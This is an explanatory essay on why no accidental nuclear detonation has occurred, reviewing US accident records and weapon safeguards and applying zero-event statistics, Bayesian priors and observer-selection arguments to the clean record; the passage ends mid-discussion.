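# What Zero Accidental Nuclear Detonations Shows About Nuclear Safeguards

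## What the record of zero covers

Nuclear weapon safety is the branch of weapons engineering that tries to keep nuclear weapons from exploding when nobody has ordered them to. Since 1945, bombers have crashed with nuclear weapons aboard, crews have jettisoned weapons into the sea, and fires have destroyed weapons on runways. There is no known case of an accidental nuclear detonation, meaning an unintended nuclear yield from a weapon in storage, transport, maintenance or an accident. Nuclear yield is the energy released by a nuclear chain reaction and excludes energy from the weapon's chemical explosives.

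Most of the public detail about nuclear weapons accidents concerns American weapons. The US Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* has 32 entries, and the department stated there that there had never been "even a partial inadvertent U.S. nuclear detonation". Ten of the entries, by a simple count, involve a high-explosive detonation, in which the chemical explosive goes off without any nuclear yield. In May 1957 a bomb fell out of a B-36 near Albuquerque, and its explosive blew a crater 25 feet across. At Palomares in Spain in 1966, after a B-52 collided with its tanker, the explosive in two of the bomber's four bombs went off when they hit the ground, releasing radioactive material. Jason Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, reported in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* (2014) that there had been no accidental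 or unauthorised nuclear detonation anywhere since the weapons came into existence. Other nuclear states have also had many accidents, according to the William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents*, but far less of that history is public.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, sets the threshold for a nuclear detonation at the energy of four pounds of TNT, released by fission or fusion. Two Los Alamos physicists, Thorn and Westervelt (1987), knew of no official definition and proposed in *Hydronuclear Experiments* that the fission energy released be at least comparable, gram for gram, to that of high explosive. The choice of definition makes little difference to the count, because they also wrote that no accident had released any nuclear energy.

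### What the zero leaves out

A nuclear weapon can go off against everyone's wishes, or against the wishes of those entitled to decide, in several largely unrelated ways. Elise Rowan's chapter in *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (Ahn, Davydov and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes accidental detonation from unauthorised launch (somebody fires a weapon without the authority to do so), accidental launch (a fault or slip sends off a missile) and miscalculated launch (a leader gives a valid order because of a false warning). None of the four has happened, but they are too different for their records to be combined into a single measure of nuclear safety.

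The records for accidental detonation and mistaken launch cannot be added together, because different things prevented each outcome. In 1979 somebody mistook a training tape for a massive Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip caused false warnings of incoming missiles. The weapons' wiring played no part in either episode; whatever prevented a launch lay in people, procedures and warning equipment. We cannot infer from a switch surviving a plane crash that an officer will read a radar screen correctly, or the reverse. The US military also treats these problems separately. *DoD nuclear mishaps*, a 1986 Defense Nuclear Agency report by Reese, gives four safety standards, with separate requirements for weapons in accidents, deliberate arming or launch without authority, inadvertent arming or launch, and physical security.

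The reporting terms make a similar distinction. A Broken Arrow is a serious nuclear weapon accident that does not risk starting a war. The Navy definitions in The Defense Monitor's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) use a separate term, Nucflash, for an event that could bring on nuclear war with the Soviet Union.

Some cases are hard to classify. In 1980, at Damascus, Arkansas, a dropped wrench socket punctured a fuel tank on a Titan II missile. The vapour exploded hours later, but the warhead survived intact. Rowan treats the explosion as related to accidental launch because it threw the missile out of its silo, although nobody launched it. For the question of whether accidents set off warheads, it counts as an ordinary but severe accident.

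### How a weapon fires, and what an accident can do to it

An implosion weapon has a core of fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) surrounded by a layer of chemical explosive. Detonators on the surface of the explosive fire together, and the shock wave squeezes the core evenly until it becomes supercritical, meaning each nucleus that splits causes, on average, more than one other to split. The chain reaction then grows exponentially.

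An arming sequence has to complete before any of that can happen. The sequence varies by weapon, but it is generally a chain of open switches. Some close only when the crew acts, and others respond to signs of a real delivery, such as a rocket's acceleration, a change in air pressure or the passage of a set time after release. A firing signal can reach the detonators only when the chain is complete. On many early bombs, one link was the ready/safe switch, which blocked the firing circuit until the crew set it to "arm" from the aircraft. Weaver notes that stray aircraft power could also turn such a switch, as could a crew member who bumped the control or played with it out of boredom.

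An accident could therefore produce a nuclear yield by either of two routes. In the electrical route, a crash or fire imitates the arming steps and supplies the firing signal, and the weapon then works as designed, possibly at full power. In the explosive route, flame or impact sets off the chemical explosive at one spot without involving the circuits. The lopsided shock wave tears the weapon apart before the core can compress properly, but whether this prevents a nuclear yield depends on the design. Reese therefore goes a little too far in calling it a built-in safety feature of implosion. Engineers call a weapon one-point safe if an explosion that starts at any single point of the high explosive gives no significant nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt describe one-point safety as something that designers had to work for and did not always achieve.

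The earliest weapons had a cruder but better protection. In a removable-core weapon, crews kept the fissile core, or capsule, apart from the explosive until shortly before use. Without the capsule in place, the explosive had no core to compress into a chain reaction, however many switches failed. The Albuquerque bomb was a removable-core weapon, and its capsule was on the aircraft but not in the bomb. The explosive in such weapons could still go off, as it did in August 1950 when a B-29 crashed and burned at an airfield in California, in an accident that killed nineteen people.

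From the late 1950s the United States moved to sealed-pit weapons, in which the fissile material sits permanently inside the explosive. The move made military sense because a sealed weapon was ready at once, and Weaver adds that it was safer for the people who handled it. Thorn and Westervelt trace the change to a new type of fission trigger, first tested in 1955, that used a little fusion fuel to raise its efficiency. These triggers could be small and light enough for missiles, and in some of them the core and the explosive could not be kept apart mechanically.

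A removable-core weapon was safe because its nuclear capsule was kept outside it. A sealed-pit weapon has every part in place, so its safety in a crash depends on switches staying open and on the explosive failing to compress the core. A bomb that burned harmlessly in 1950 with its capsule in a box is therefore evidence about the practice of storing capsules separately, but almost no evidence about the switches used in 1961.

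### Always and never

The weapons' owners wanted them always to detonate when the president ordered it and never at any other time or for any other reason. These two requirements made the obvious remedy, adding more switches, a problem. An article in War on the Rocks credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming this the "always/never" dilemma. *Always/Never*, Sandia National Laboratories' announcement of a documentary on the subject, defines "never" as no detonation through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malicious intent.

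The halves conflict because adding switches can make a weapon safer but also makes it less reliable. Suppose, using invented figures, that a switch closes on command 99 times in 100 and that a crash wrongly closes it once in 100. With three such switches in a row, the weapon works on command about 97 times in 100. A crash closes all three only once in a million, provided that they fail independently. But one fire or short circuit can defeat several switches together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Multiplying the three figures is then invalid, and the real chance could be much nearer to one in a hundred than to one in a million.

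Commanders could see the duds in this trade-off, but the benefit was harder to see because accidents had so far ended without a nuclear yield anyway. When Sandia engineers in the late 1950s pressed for switches on missile warheads that would close only on sensing a real flight, the Army objected, in Weaver's account, that another switch would hurt reliability. Pride also played a part. The National Security Archive (2022), introducing a declassified history by the former Sandia official William Stevens, recounts that Sandia staff had labelled these devices "goofproofers", and that Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

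The argument continued after the early weapons. In the 1980s safety experts wanted the warhead for the Trident submarine missile to use an insensitive high explosive, a type that resists heat and impact. The Navy overruled them, Burr (2014) writes, because the extra weight would have reduced the missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry. Burr also quotes Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, who thought that practice had leaned "much more strongly toward always". Blair's examples mostly concern launch control, such as Minuteman missiles that had no locking codes until 1977, so they bear on unauthorised use more than on accidents. The Navy's decision is more relevant to accidents. Accidental detonations stayed at zero even though the institutions responsible for the weapons did not always put safety first.

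### Two explanations for the same zero

People drew conclusions from the clean record long before historians did. Weaver describes overconfidence in the early decades, when existing practice could seem good enough because no weapon had gone off. In statements after accidents, the military called the chances of a nuclear explosion "so remote that they can be ruled out completely". The National Security Archive instead writes that the world "has been lucky".

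Each position amounts to a claim about the conditional detonation probability, the chance of a nuclear yield given that an accident has happened. According to the reliability explanation, the safeguards made that chance very small in every accident. According to the luck explanation, it was fairly large in at least some accidents, and the detonation simply did not come. (The truth could well be a mixture, with reliable weapons in one decade and lucky ones in another.)

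A record of zero detonations is more likely than not under both the reliability explanation and the luck explanation. If separate accidents have chances p₁, p₂, …, pₙ of producing a nuclear yield, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Under the reliability explanation, if every p is one in a million, the limit that the US standard sets for a weapon in an accident, the chance of no detonation in 32 accidents is 99.997 per cent. Under the luck explanation, if five of those accidents each had a one in ten chance of a detonation and the rest had none, the chance of no detonation is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

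The zero is still some evidence of reliability, because reliable safeguards are about 1.7 times as likely as luck to produce it. Somebody who began undecided between reliability and luck would end up only about 63 per cent confident in reliability. If there had been fifty dangerous accidents, luck would produce a clean record only about once in 200 times, and the same zero would be strong evidence for the safeguards. In a passage about the Challenger disaster that Weaver quotes, the physicist Richard Feynman compared this sort of comfort to surviving the first shot at Russian roulette. An empty revolver always clicks, and one with a single round in six chambers clicks five times in six, so one click favours the empty revolver by only six to five.

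How strongly the zero supports reliability therefore depends, among other things, on the number of exposures, meaning occasions when a safeguard was tested and could have failed. The number of accidents is a poor substitute. A crash that destroys a bomb with no core in it is not an exposure for the firing switches, because their failure could not cause a nuclear yield. Four bombs that fall from the same aircraft, as at Palomares, might count as four exposures or something closer to one, depending on how closely their chances of failure were linked. With a sound count of exposures, a statistician can calculate a zero-event bound, which is the highest failure probability still compatible, at a stated confidence, with having seen no failures.

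A bound of that sort holds only for cases like those counted. Engineers use the term "abnormal environment" for conditions outside normal storage and operation, such as fire, crash, crushing, lightning and immersion. A weapon that did not detonate in a fire might still detonate when struck by lightning. According to Weaver, Sandia's own safety group concluded in the late 1960s that too few weapons had been in accidents to support any statistics, and that the range of possible accidents was too wide for past accidents to be much of a guide to future ones. In a near miss, such as the famous 1961 crash at Goldsboro, North Carolina, some safeguards fail and the others, or chance, prevent a detonation. Even a near miss shows only how one weapon behaved under one set of conditions.

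An inference from zero also needs some assurance that people would have noticed a failure. Hospitals, banks and software companies often lack that assurance because many of their failures go unnoticed. Nobody would overlook a nuclear explosion, except perhaps one with a very small yield. In 1956, a B-47 hit a storage building in England containing Mark 6 bombs, each of which held about 8,000 pounds of TNT, according to The Defense Monitor. If one had exploded, nobody could have heard an added nuclear yield equivalent to four pounds of TNT, but it would have left fresh fission products for a radiation survey to find. A yield large enough to matter to anyone nearby would have been obvious without a survey.

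Occasions when safeguards could have failed are much easier to miss than a detonation. In 2008 a maintenance crew at F. E. Warren Air Force Base opened a Minuteman III silo to look into a faulty sensor reading and found that a fire had burned unnoticed beneath the nuclear missile five days earlier.

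## How many accidents there were, and how many could have produced a nuclear yield

Counts of American nuclear weapon accidents range from 13 to more than 1,000, but they mostly cover different kinds of events and different years. At most half of the 32 accidents on the main official list could have produced a nuclear yield if the safeguards had failed.

### Why the counts differ

In 1968 the official American list had 13 Broken Arrows. A chronology that the Department of Defense released that year seems to have had 14, because the department's 1981 list has marks against 12 entries that the two share and a note about two that it dropped. One of these was a Titan I missile that had supposedly burned in its silo in Washington state. Researchers later found that only a small rocket had fired by accident. In the other, a warhead came off a Terrier missile, fell eight feet and suffered a dent,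 which the department downgraded to a "significant incident". (The 13 may simply be the chronology as it stood before the crash at Thule, Greenland, in January 1968.)

The Air Force released 26 accident summaries in 1977. According to Unredacted, a blog about declassified documents, the 1980 explosion at Damascus then prompted the Department of Defense to prepare a fuller list of 32 accidents. Twenty of these were missing from the 1968 chronology, but 18 of the twenty happened before 1968, so the official total more than doubled mainly because officials disclosed old accidents.

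An event gets onto the list because of its outcome. The department's definition covers a launch or firing that could risk war, a nuclear detonation, an explosion or fire in a weapon or its radioactive parts, contamination, the loss or theft of a weapon (including jettisoning it), and any "public hazard, actual or implied". Apart from nuclear detonation itself, none of these criteria measures how near a weapon came to a nuclear yield. A bomb without a core counts if its crew drops it into the sea. In Drollette's *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), Schlosser, the journalist who wrote *Command and Control*, points out that a lightning strike on a Jupiter missile technically would not count. None of the 32 entries describes the lightning that hit four Jupiters in Italy, which fired some of their batteries and caused two of the warheads to release tritium, a gas that boosts a fission explosion,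 into their cores.

The figure of 1,200 comes from a 1970 report ordered by Sandia and cited in Nextgov's *Q&A* (2013), an interview with Schlosser about the book. The report found that at least 1,200 nuclear weapons had been in "significant" incidents and accidents between 1950 and March 1968. It was very probably *Accident Environments*. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recalls that a Sandia vice president, Jack Howard, called a meeting on nuclear safety in late February 1968 and asked an engineer, Tom Brumleve, to decide how much effort to put into defining abnormal environments. A task group formed and published *Accident Environments* about two years later. The sponsor, date and subject all fit, and March 1968 is a natural cut-off for a group that started work that spring.

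The figure of 1,200 counts weapons rather than events, so an incident involving one truck with six warheads could add six to the total. The group's definition of "significant" is less certain. In military usage, a significant incident (code-named Bent Spear by the Navy) ranked just below an accident, and the denting of the Terrier warhead qualified as a significant incident. The size of the figure also suggests a low threshold. The services reported poorly until 1959 and reported about 130 events a year after that, so the 1,200 weapons are very unlikely to be only the worst cases. The figure shows how often something went wrong around a weapon, not how many times a nuclear explosion could have happened.

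### Accidents missing from the official list

The Department of Defense wrote in 1981 that its list of nuclear weapons accidents was complete "to the best of our knowledge." Its researchers had reviewed all the available records that winter. Because reporting rules had varied among the services, they thought it "possible but not likely" that an early accident had gone unreported. There was some reason even then to doubt that the list was complete. The Defense Monitor cited a Newsweek report that President Kennedy, who took office in January 1961, had heard of more than 60 accidents involving nuclear weapons since the Second World War. The official list has 21 through the end of January 1961, including Goldsboro.

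Schlosser's case against the list rests largely on a document he obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, the Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (1967). By his count, it covers about 1,000 events from July 1957 to March 1967. He told Drollette that Stevens and Bob Peurifoy, the two leading safety engineers at Sandia, had never seen the document or heard of many of the events in it.

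The entries up to November 1959 cover 43 accidents and 36 incidents. Only about a dozen of the accidents match anything on the official list. Many of the rest were ordinary mishaps in handling heavy objects. Bombs fell off trailers and hoists, and workers crushed detonators while fitting other parts. One crewman, after a 22-hour mission, hit the bomb release instead of the lever for the bomb bay doors. In an incident the following winter, a driver dozed off and overturned a van full of warhead components.

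In six of the 43 accidents, a firing current reached the detonators of an inert bomb, which makes these accidents more relevant to the electrical safeguards. In one, a crew lowered a Mark 6 training bomb from an aircraft without disconnecting its arming wires. The wires pulled out, as they would in a real drop, and the normal firing sequence ran to the end. The agency had three more reports of very similar accidents with the same result. Because the bombs were inert and at least two had their arming plugs or switches already set to arm, these accidents are a poor guide to how a live weapon would behave in its normal state. They do show that a handling mistake could trigger a complete firing sequence, and the official list includes no similar accidents.

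Schlosser describes similar incidents with live weapons. According to one document, a rocket-propelled version of the Mark 7 bomb had its X-unit charged when a crew unloaded it from a Navy aircraft in the spring of 1960. The X-unit stores the electricity that fires the detonators, so the weapon was nearly ready to go off. But the Mark 7 took a removable capsule, so whether a nuclear yield was possible depended on where the capsule was.

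At least two events seem to meet the department's definition of an accident but are missing from its list of 32. In January 1961, at Lakenheath in England, an F-100D fighter dropped its fuel tanks when the pilot started the engine. The fuel caught fire and engulfed a fully assembled Mark 28 hydrogen bomb until firefighters put it out. This fire could perhaps have caused a nuclear yield, and Schlosser says that the American and British governments both denied it had happened. The list does include an almost identical accident at a Pacific base in January 1959, which could not have caused a nuclear yield because the bomb's capsule was nowhere near the aircraft. The second missing event, recorded in the Defense Atomic Support Agency document, was a fire in a storage building that burned the explosive of a T-4, a nuclear demolition charge.

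Some of the other examples look less alarming in the original. Nextgov quotes Schlosser on smoke pouring from a W-31 warhead after a short circuit, and on an aircraft carrier's elevator crushing a Boar missile. According to what appear to be the agency's entries for these events, the short circuit burned the W-31's batteries but no firing component operated, and inspectors saw no damage to the Boar's warhead.

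If an unlisted accident threatened a complete weapon and ended without a nuclear yield, it is one more exposure that the safeguards survived. Under-reporting of such accidents would mean that accidents were more frequent than the lists show, but the additional cases would also be evidence for a lower chance of detonation in each accident.

### The 32 accidents, sorted

The official list has gaps, but it is the best place to start because it gives a date and an outcome for nearly every event. The table below sorts its entries by what each accident could have tested. The "no core" group includes every entry in which the weapon had no core inside it or there was no complete weapon. The table treats weapons in entries after 1959 as sealed-pit designs, because sealed pits were standard by then and none of those entries mentions a separate nuclear capsule. Question marks show where the configuration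 is unclear from the sources. The weapon counts cover weapons that fell, crashed, burned or were struck. Where the official summary gives no number, the counts draw on The Defense Monitor and the Defense Atomic Support Agency.

| Group | Date and place | Weapons | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No core | Feb 1950, off British Columbia | 1 | Crew jettisoned bomb; explosive detonated |
| No core | Apr 1950, Manzano Base, New Mexico | 1 | Crash; some explosive burned |
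| No core | Jul 1950, Lebanon, Ohio | 1 | Crash; explosive detonated |
| No core | Aug 1950, Fairfield-Suisun, California | 1 | Crash and fire; explosive detonated |
| No core | Nov 1950, over water outside the US | 1 | Crew jettisoned bomb; explosive detonated |
| No core | Mar 1956, Mediterranean | 0 | Aircraft vanished with two capsules and no bomb |
| No core | Jul 1956, Lakenheath, England | 3 | Bomber hit storage building |
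| No core | May 1957, Albuquerque, New Mexico | 1 | Bomb fell from aircraft; explosive detonated |
| No core | Jul 1957, Atlantic | 2 | Crew jettisoned bombs; no detonation |
| No core | Oct 1957, Homestead, Florida | 1 | Crash and fire; two weak detonations |
| No core | Feb 1958, Savannah, Georgia | 1 | Crew jettisoned bomb; searchers never found it |
| No core | Mar 1958, Florence, South Carolina | 1 | Bomb fell from aircraft; explosive detonated |
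| No core | Jan 1959, Pacific base | 1 | Fuel fire under parked fighter |
| No core | Sep 1959, Pacific, off the US coast | 1 | Aircraft crashed at sea; weapon lost |
| No core | Nov 1963, Medina Base, Texas | 0 | Explosive from dismantled weapons detonated |
| No core | Oct 1965, Wright-Patterson, Ohio | 0 | Fire; weapon components only |
| Sealed pit, explosive did not detonate | Oct 1959, Hardinsburg, Kentucky (?) | 2 | Mid-air collision; sources disagree about burning |
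| Sealed pit, explosive did not detonate | Mar 1961, Yuba City, California | 2 | Crash tore bombs from aircraft |
| Sealed pit, explosive did not detonate | Jan 1964, Cumberland, Maryland | 2 | Crash; bombs fairly intact |
| Sealed pit, explosive did not detonate | Dec 1964, Ellsworth, South Dakota | 1 | Warhead fell about 75 feet down silo |
| Sealed pit, explosive did not detonate | Dec 1965, Pacific (?) | 1 | Aircraft rolled off carrier; weapon lost |
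| Sealed pit, explosive did not detonate | Sep 1980, Damascus, Arkansas | 1 | Missile exploded; warhead intact |
| Sealed pit, explosive burned or detonated | Nov 1958, Dyess, Texas (?) | 1 | Crash; explosive detonated |
| Sealed pit, explosive burned or detonated | Nov 1958, Chennault, Louisiana (?) | 1 | Fire on the ground destroyed bomb |
| Sealed pit, explosive burned or detonated | Jul 1959, Barksdale, Louisiana (?) | 3 | Crash; fire destroyed one bomb |
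| Sealed pit, explosive burned or detonated | Jun 1960, McGuire, New Jersey | 1 | Missile fire destroyed warhead |
| Sealed pit, explosive burned or detonated | Dec 1964, Bunker Hill, Indiana | 5 | Taxiing accident; parts of bombs burned |
| Sealed pit, explosive burned or detonated | Jan 1966, Palomares, Spain | 4 | Mid-air collision; explosive in two detonated |
| Sealed pit, explosive burned or detonated | Jan 1968, Thule, Greenland | 4 | Crash and fire destroyed all four |
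| Arming sequence partly run | Jan 1961, Goldsboro, North Carolina | 2 | Bomber broke up in flight |
| Unclear | Jan 1958, overseas base | 1 | Fire on runway; capsule inside bomb but drawn back |
| Unclear | Spring 1968, Atlantic | Unknown | Details classified |

In 16 of the 32 accidents, the weapon had no core. Schlosser gives the same number for accidents that could not have led to a nuclear detonation. The accidents without a core involved one weapon each, while the other 16 involved at least 31 weapons in total, because later bombers often carried several bombs.

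A few of these placements are judgements. In the January 1958 fire at the overseas base, the bomb was in what the Department of Defense calls "strike configuration". According to the Defense Atomic Support Agency entry that matches this fire, the capsule was inside the bomb, but drawn back on the mechanism that would move it into place before an attack. That mechanism would have had to run before the bomb could produce a nuclear yield. The Dyess bomb most likely had a sealed pit. Censors have removed details of it, but the agency describes a "one-point" detonation of the weapon's primary, the fission stage that sets off a hydrogen bomb, and the department says nuclear materials were found near the crash. The department says one of the Hardinsburg bombs partly burned, but the agency says neither did. According to The Defense Monitor, the classified loss in spring 1968 may be that of the submarine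 Scorpion.

Very few accidents tested whether detonating a weapon's high explosive could produce a nuclear yield. The official summaries list ten accidents in which high explosive detonated, but in eight of them the weapon had no core. That leaves Palomares, where the explosive in two bombs detonated, and probably Dyess, where it detonated in one. Thule would add four more weapons if the explosive detonated there, which was The Defense Monitor's view, but the official summary mentions only fire. So at most three of the listed accidents tested one-point safety, on a total of two to seven weapons.

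At most 14 accidents, involving 30 weapons, could have produced a nuclear yield by the electrical route, excluding the two unclear cases. Several of these accidents tested the safeguards only weakly. At Cumberland the safety switches were set to safe and the bombs had no electrical connection to the aircraft. At Ellsworth the fall tore away the batteries, leaving the re-entry vehicle, the part of the missile that carries the warhead, without power. Petersen (1965), in *Report of Minuteman Accident Involving a Mk 11 Re-entry Vehicle*, identifies the warhead as a Mark 56, so the accident did at least test a known design. The fires are harder to judge because the official summaries contain almost no information about how the circuits behaved in the heat. Goldsboro is the only accident in which an arming sequence is known to have run most of the way.

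Statistics drawn from this list should therefore use about 14 accidents, not 32, and two or three for questions about one-point safety.

### Other countries, and the years after 1980

No country has had an accidental nuclear detonation, but these counts cover only American accidents. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) finds almost no documentary evidence about Soviet accidents, although he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. Data on British and French accidents are similarly lacking. Foreign accidents also may not resemble American ones. Podvig finds no sign that Soviet bombers ever flew patrols with nuclear weapons aboard, and such patrols produced some of the worst American accidents.

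The official American total has hardly changed since 1981. In 1986 Reese covered the same years, 1950 to 1980, and Drollette reported in 2023 that the military still put the number at no more than 32. Schlosser says that a 2007 flight that mistakenly carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana does not technically count as an accident. Later releases have mostly added detail about old accidents. After a request in 2015, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons laboratories, released censored versions of three Sandia accident summaries from 1966, 1968 and 1971. In 2021 it released reports on the Goldsboro and Ellsworth missile accidents, both already on the official list, and the National Security Archive later republished those reports.

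Thirty-one of the 32 accidents had happened by the spring of 1968. That year the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air, partly because of the accidents at Palomares and Thule, and Sandia set up a department under Stevens to look for safer weapon designs. The list has almost no accidents that could have tested the designs that followed. The only later accident listed, at Damascus, involved a Titan II, a type of missile in service since 1963.

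## What zero detonations imply statistically

If 32 accidents caused no nuclear detonations, we can rule out, at the conventional 95 per cent confidence level, a probability of detonation above about 9 per cent per accident. The American standard for a weapon in an accident is one in a million, which is almost 90,000 times lower. The record is therefore strong evidence against some very pessimistic views of the weapons, but it provides little evidence about whether they met the standard.

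### The rule of three

Suppose that every accident has the same chance p of producing a nuclear yield, and that the outcome of one accident has no effect on the next. The chance that n accidents all pass without a detonation is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make a clean record surprising. A statistician decides how much surprise is too much, usually 5 per cent, and solves for the p that produces it:

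(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This p is the zero-event bound. It is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies* (Semkow, 2023) gives a general version, ln(1/α)/n, for counts of rare events such as radioactive decays, where α is the chosen level of surprise.

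For 32 accidents, the exact bound is 8.9 per cent and the shortcut gives 9.4. If p were 8.9 per cent, 32 accidents would produce nearly three detonations on average, but there would still be a one in twenty chance of none. The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is over repeated use, not the probability that p lies below this particular bound. Calculating that probability requires a prior opinion about p.

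The observed frequency of zero is misleading on its own because it doesn't reflect the number of tests. *Estimating Uncertainty for Meeting Probabilistic Goals* (Darby, 2018), a set of slides for a nuclear safety workshop, compares ten tests without a failure to a million. The observed frequency is zero in both cases, but at 90 per cent confidence the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.20 after ten tests and 2.3 in a million after a million tests.

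The bound depends entirely on n, and the previous section found several possible values of n.

| What counts as one exposure | n | Exact bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents that detonated a sealed-pit weapon's high explosive (at most) | 3 | 63% | no use |
| Weapons whose explosive detonated in those accidents (at most) | 7 | 35% | 43% |
| Accidents that could have detonated a weapon electrically (at most) | 14 | 19% | 21% |
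| Weapons in those accidents | 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| All officially listed accidents | 32 | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| Weapons in "significant" incidents, 1950 to March 1968 | 1,200 | 0.25% | 0.25% |

The bottom row has the tightest bound but is probably the least informative. Many of those 1,200 weapons had been in minor mishaps, such as a fall from a truck, and an unknown share had no core. The chance of detonation per plane crash could be far higher than the bound of 0.25 per cent per mishap. The row for 14 accidents is a better guide to the electrical safeguards, but it excludes only probabilities above about one in five. The accident record excludes almost no failure probabilities for one-point safety.

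n would have to be about three million to bring the bound down to one in a million. American forces had about 1.7 listed accidents a year between 1950 and the spring of 1968, so collecting three million at that rate would take nearly two million years. Even at 130 reported events a year, the rate after 1959, it would take 23,000 years. Darby likewise concludes that deliberate testing requires prohibitively large samples when each trial destroys a unique component in an abnormal environment. None of this is evidence against the weapons, because a stockpile that met the standard would have left the same record of 32 accidents and no detonations.

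### Fewer accidents or safer weapons

The yearly risk of an accidental detonation is roughly the product of two numbers:

yearly risk ≈ accidents per year × conditional detonation probability

The long quiet since the 1960s is good evidence that the first number fell. Airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed bombers in the air, ended the day after the Thule crash in January 1968, according to Weaver, and only one of the 32 listed accidents (Damascus, in 1980) came after that spring. The rule of three works for rates as well as for trials, so 46 years without a listed accident put the current rate below 3/46, or about one accident every 15 years. That is a fall of at least 25-fold from the rate before the spring of 1968. (Weaver notes that fires and other incidents have gone on since 1980, but they left the weapons undamaged and so fell short of the definition of an accident.)

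The bound on the conditional detonation probability has not changed since 1980, because a year without an accident adds nothing to n. Suppose that probability was 5 per cent throughout, which is consistent with the clean record. The yearly risk would have been about 8.5 per cent before the spring of 1968 and would now be at most about 0.3 per cent, even though no weapon had become safer. This is a plausible description of the 1970s and 1980s. By Weaver's account, only half the stockpile had Sandia's improved electrical safety design in 1990, more than twenty years after engineers first recommended it.

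Eighty-one years without an accidental detonation give an upper bound of 3/81, or 3.7 per cent a year. This calculation treats every year as an equal test of the safeguards, although 1961 was a harder test than 2011. It also produces a single average for a period in which the practice of flying armed bombers, the number of weapons and their design all changed.

Years without accidents do provide evidence about detonations that need no accident, such as a weapon in storage going off because its parts fail. For these detonations, each weapon's service life counts as one exposure. Stevens uses 10,000 as a round figure for the stockpile, and 10,000 service lives without a spontaneous detonation would put an upper bound of three in 10,000 on the probability per weapon. The American limit for normal storage and operation is one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime, so even with the largest sample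 available, the bound is 300,000 times the limit.

### Adding a prior

The zero-event bound gives an upper limit on p but no best estimate. To get a best estimate, a statistician needs a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of p seemed before the accidents. The statistician then uses Bayes' theorem, multiplying the prior at each p by the chance of no detonations in n accidents, (1 − p)ⁿ, and rescaling the results so the probabilities total 1.

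Pierre-Simon Laplace used the uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After n clean accidents, it gives an average p of 1/(n + 2). For 32 accidents this is 1/34, or 2.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent chance that p is below 8.7 per cent. Semkow points out that the uniform prior changes form when one rewrites the unknown quantity in other terms. Harold Jeffreys designed a prior that avoids this problem. For a probability, it puts extra weight near 0 and 1, and the average after n clean accidents is 0.5/(n + 1). For 32 accidents this is 1.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent chance that p is below 5.8 per cent.

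With 14 serious accidents and no detonations, the average probability of a nuclear explosion per accident is 6.3 per cent under Laplace's prior and 3.3 per cent under Jeffreys's. Even the lower figure would have alarmed anyone who believed it.

But those figures come largely from the priors themselves. Under the uniform prior, the probability that p is below one in a million starts at one in a million and rises to 33 in a million after 32 accidents without a nuclear detonation. Under Jeffreys's prior, it rises from 0.06 per cent to 0.64 per cent. After the same accidents, an observer using Jeffreys's prior is almost 200 times more confident that the weapons meet the standard than one using the uniform prior, but both remain very doubtful because they started that way. An engineer who knew how the weapons worked would have put much more of the prior on tiny values of p, and most of it would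 have stayed there after the accidents. Darby warns of this situation, in which a biased prior dominates the result because there are too few data to correct it.

### What the accidents themselves contribute

A likelihood ratio compares how well two values of p predict the record, without using a prior. If p is one in a million, 32 accidents without a detonation are almost certain. The chance of that record is 72 per cent if p is one in a hundred and 3.4 per cent if p is one in ten. The record therefore favours one in a million over one in a hundred by about 1.4 to 1, and over one in ten by about 29 to 1.

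Someone who initially thought detonation probabilities of one in a million and one in a hundred equally likely would end up only 58 per cent confident in the lower figure. If the choice were between one in a million and one in ten, they would end up 97 per cent confident. Between one in a million and one in a thousand, the likelihood ratio is 1.03, so the absence of detonations barely helps to distinguish them.

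These ratios use all 32 accidents, including the 16 in which there was no core to detonate. If we count only the 14 relevant accidents, the ratio against one in a hundred falls to 1.15 and the ratio against one in ten to 4.4. The strongest statistical claim for the weapons' safety, that the chance of detonation per accident cannot have been as high as one in ten, therefore depends heavily on counting accidents that did not test the firing circuits. A ratio of 4.4 to 1 is still useful evidence, but it would not settle an argument between an optimist and a pessimist.

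A single detonation would have been much stronger evidence than none. The chance of exactly one detonation in 32 accidents is about 23 per cent if p is one in a hundred and about 3 in 100,000 if p is one in a million, so one detonation would have favoured the higher figure by some 7,300 to 1. Each accident could therefore have come close to refuting the standard, but an accident without a detonation could add very little support for it.

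### Whether survivors see a biased record

One objection applies to any record of disasters that did not happen. If the disaster would have killed the people who keep the records, they were bound to find a clean one. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, works out the size of this effect for natural catastrophes such as giant volcanic eruptions. Let P be the chance that the catastrophe happens in some past period and Q the chance that observers exist afterwards if it does. Among histories that contain observers, the share with the catastrophe in their past is PQ/(1 − P + PQ), which is never more than P. Ćirković divides P by this share to get an overconfidence factor:

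η = (1 − P + PQ)/Q

With P at one half and Q at one tenth, observers find the catastrophe in their past only about 9 per cent of the time, so η is 5.5 and they would underestimate the danger more than fivefold. As Q approaches zero, η grows without limit, and the past gives no information about how likely an event is if nobody survives it.

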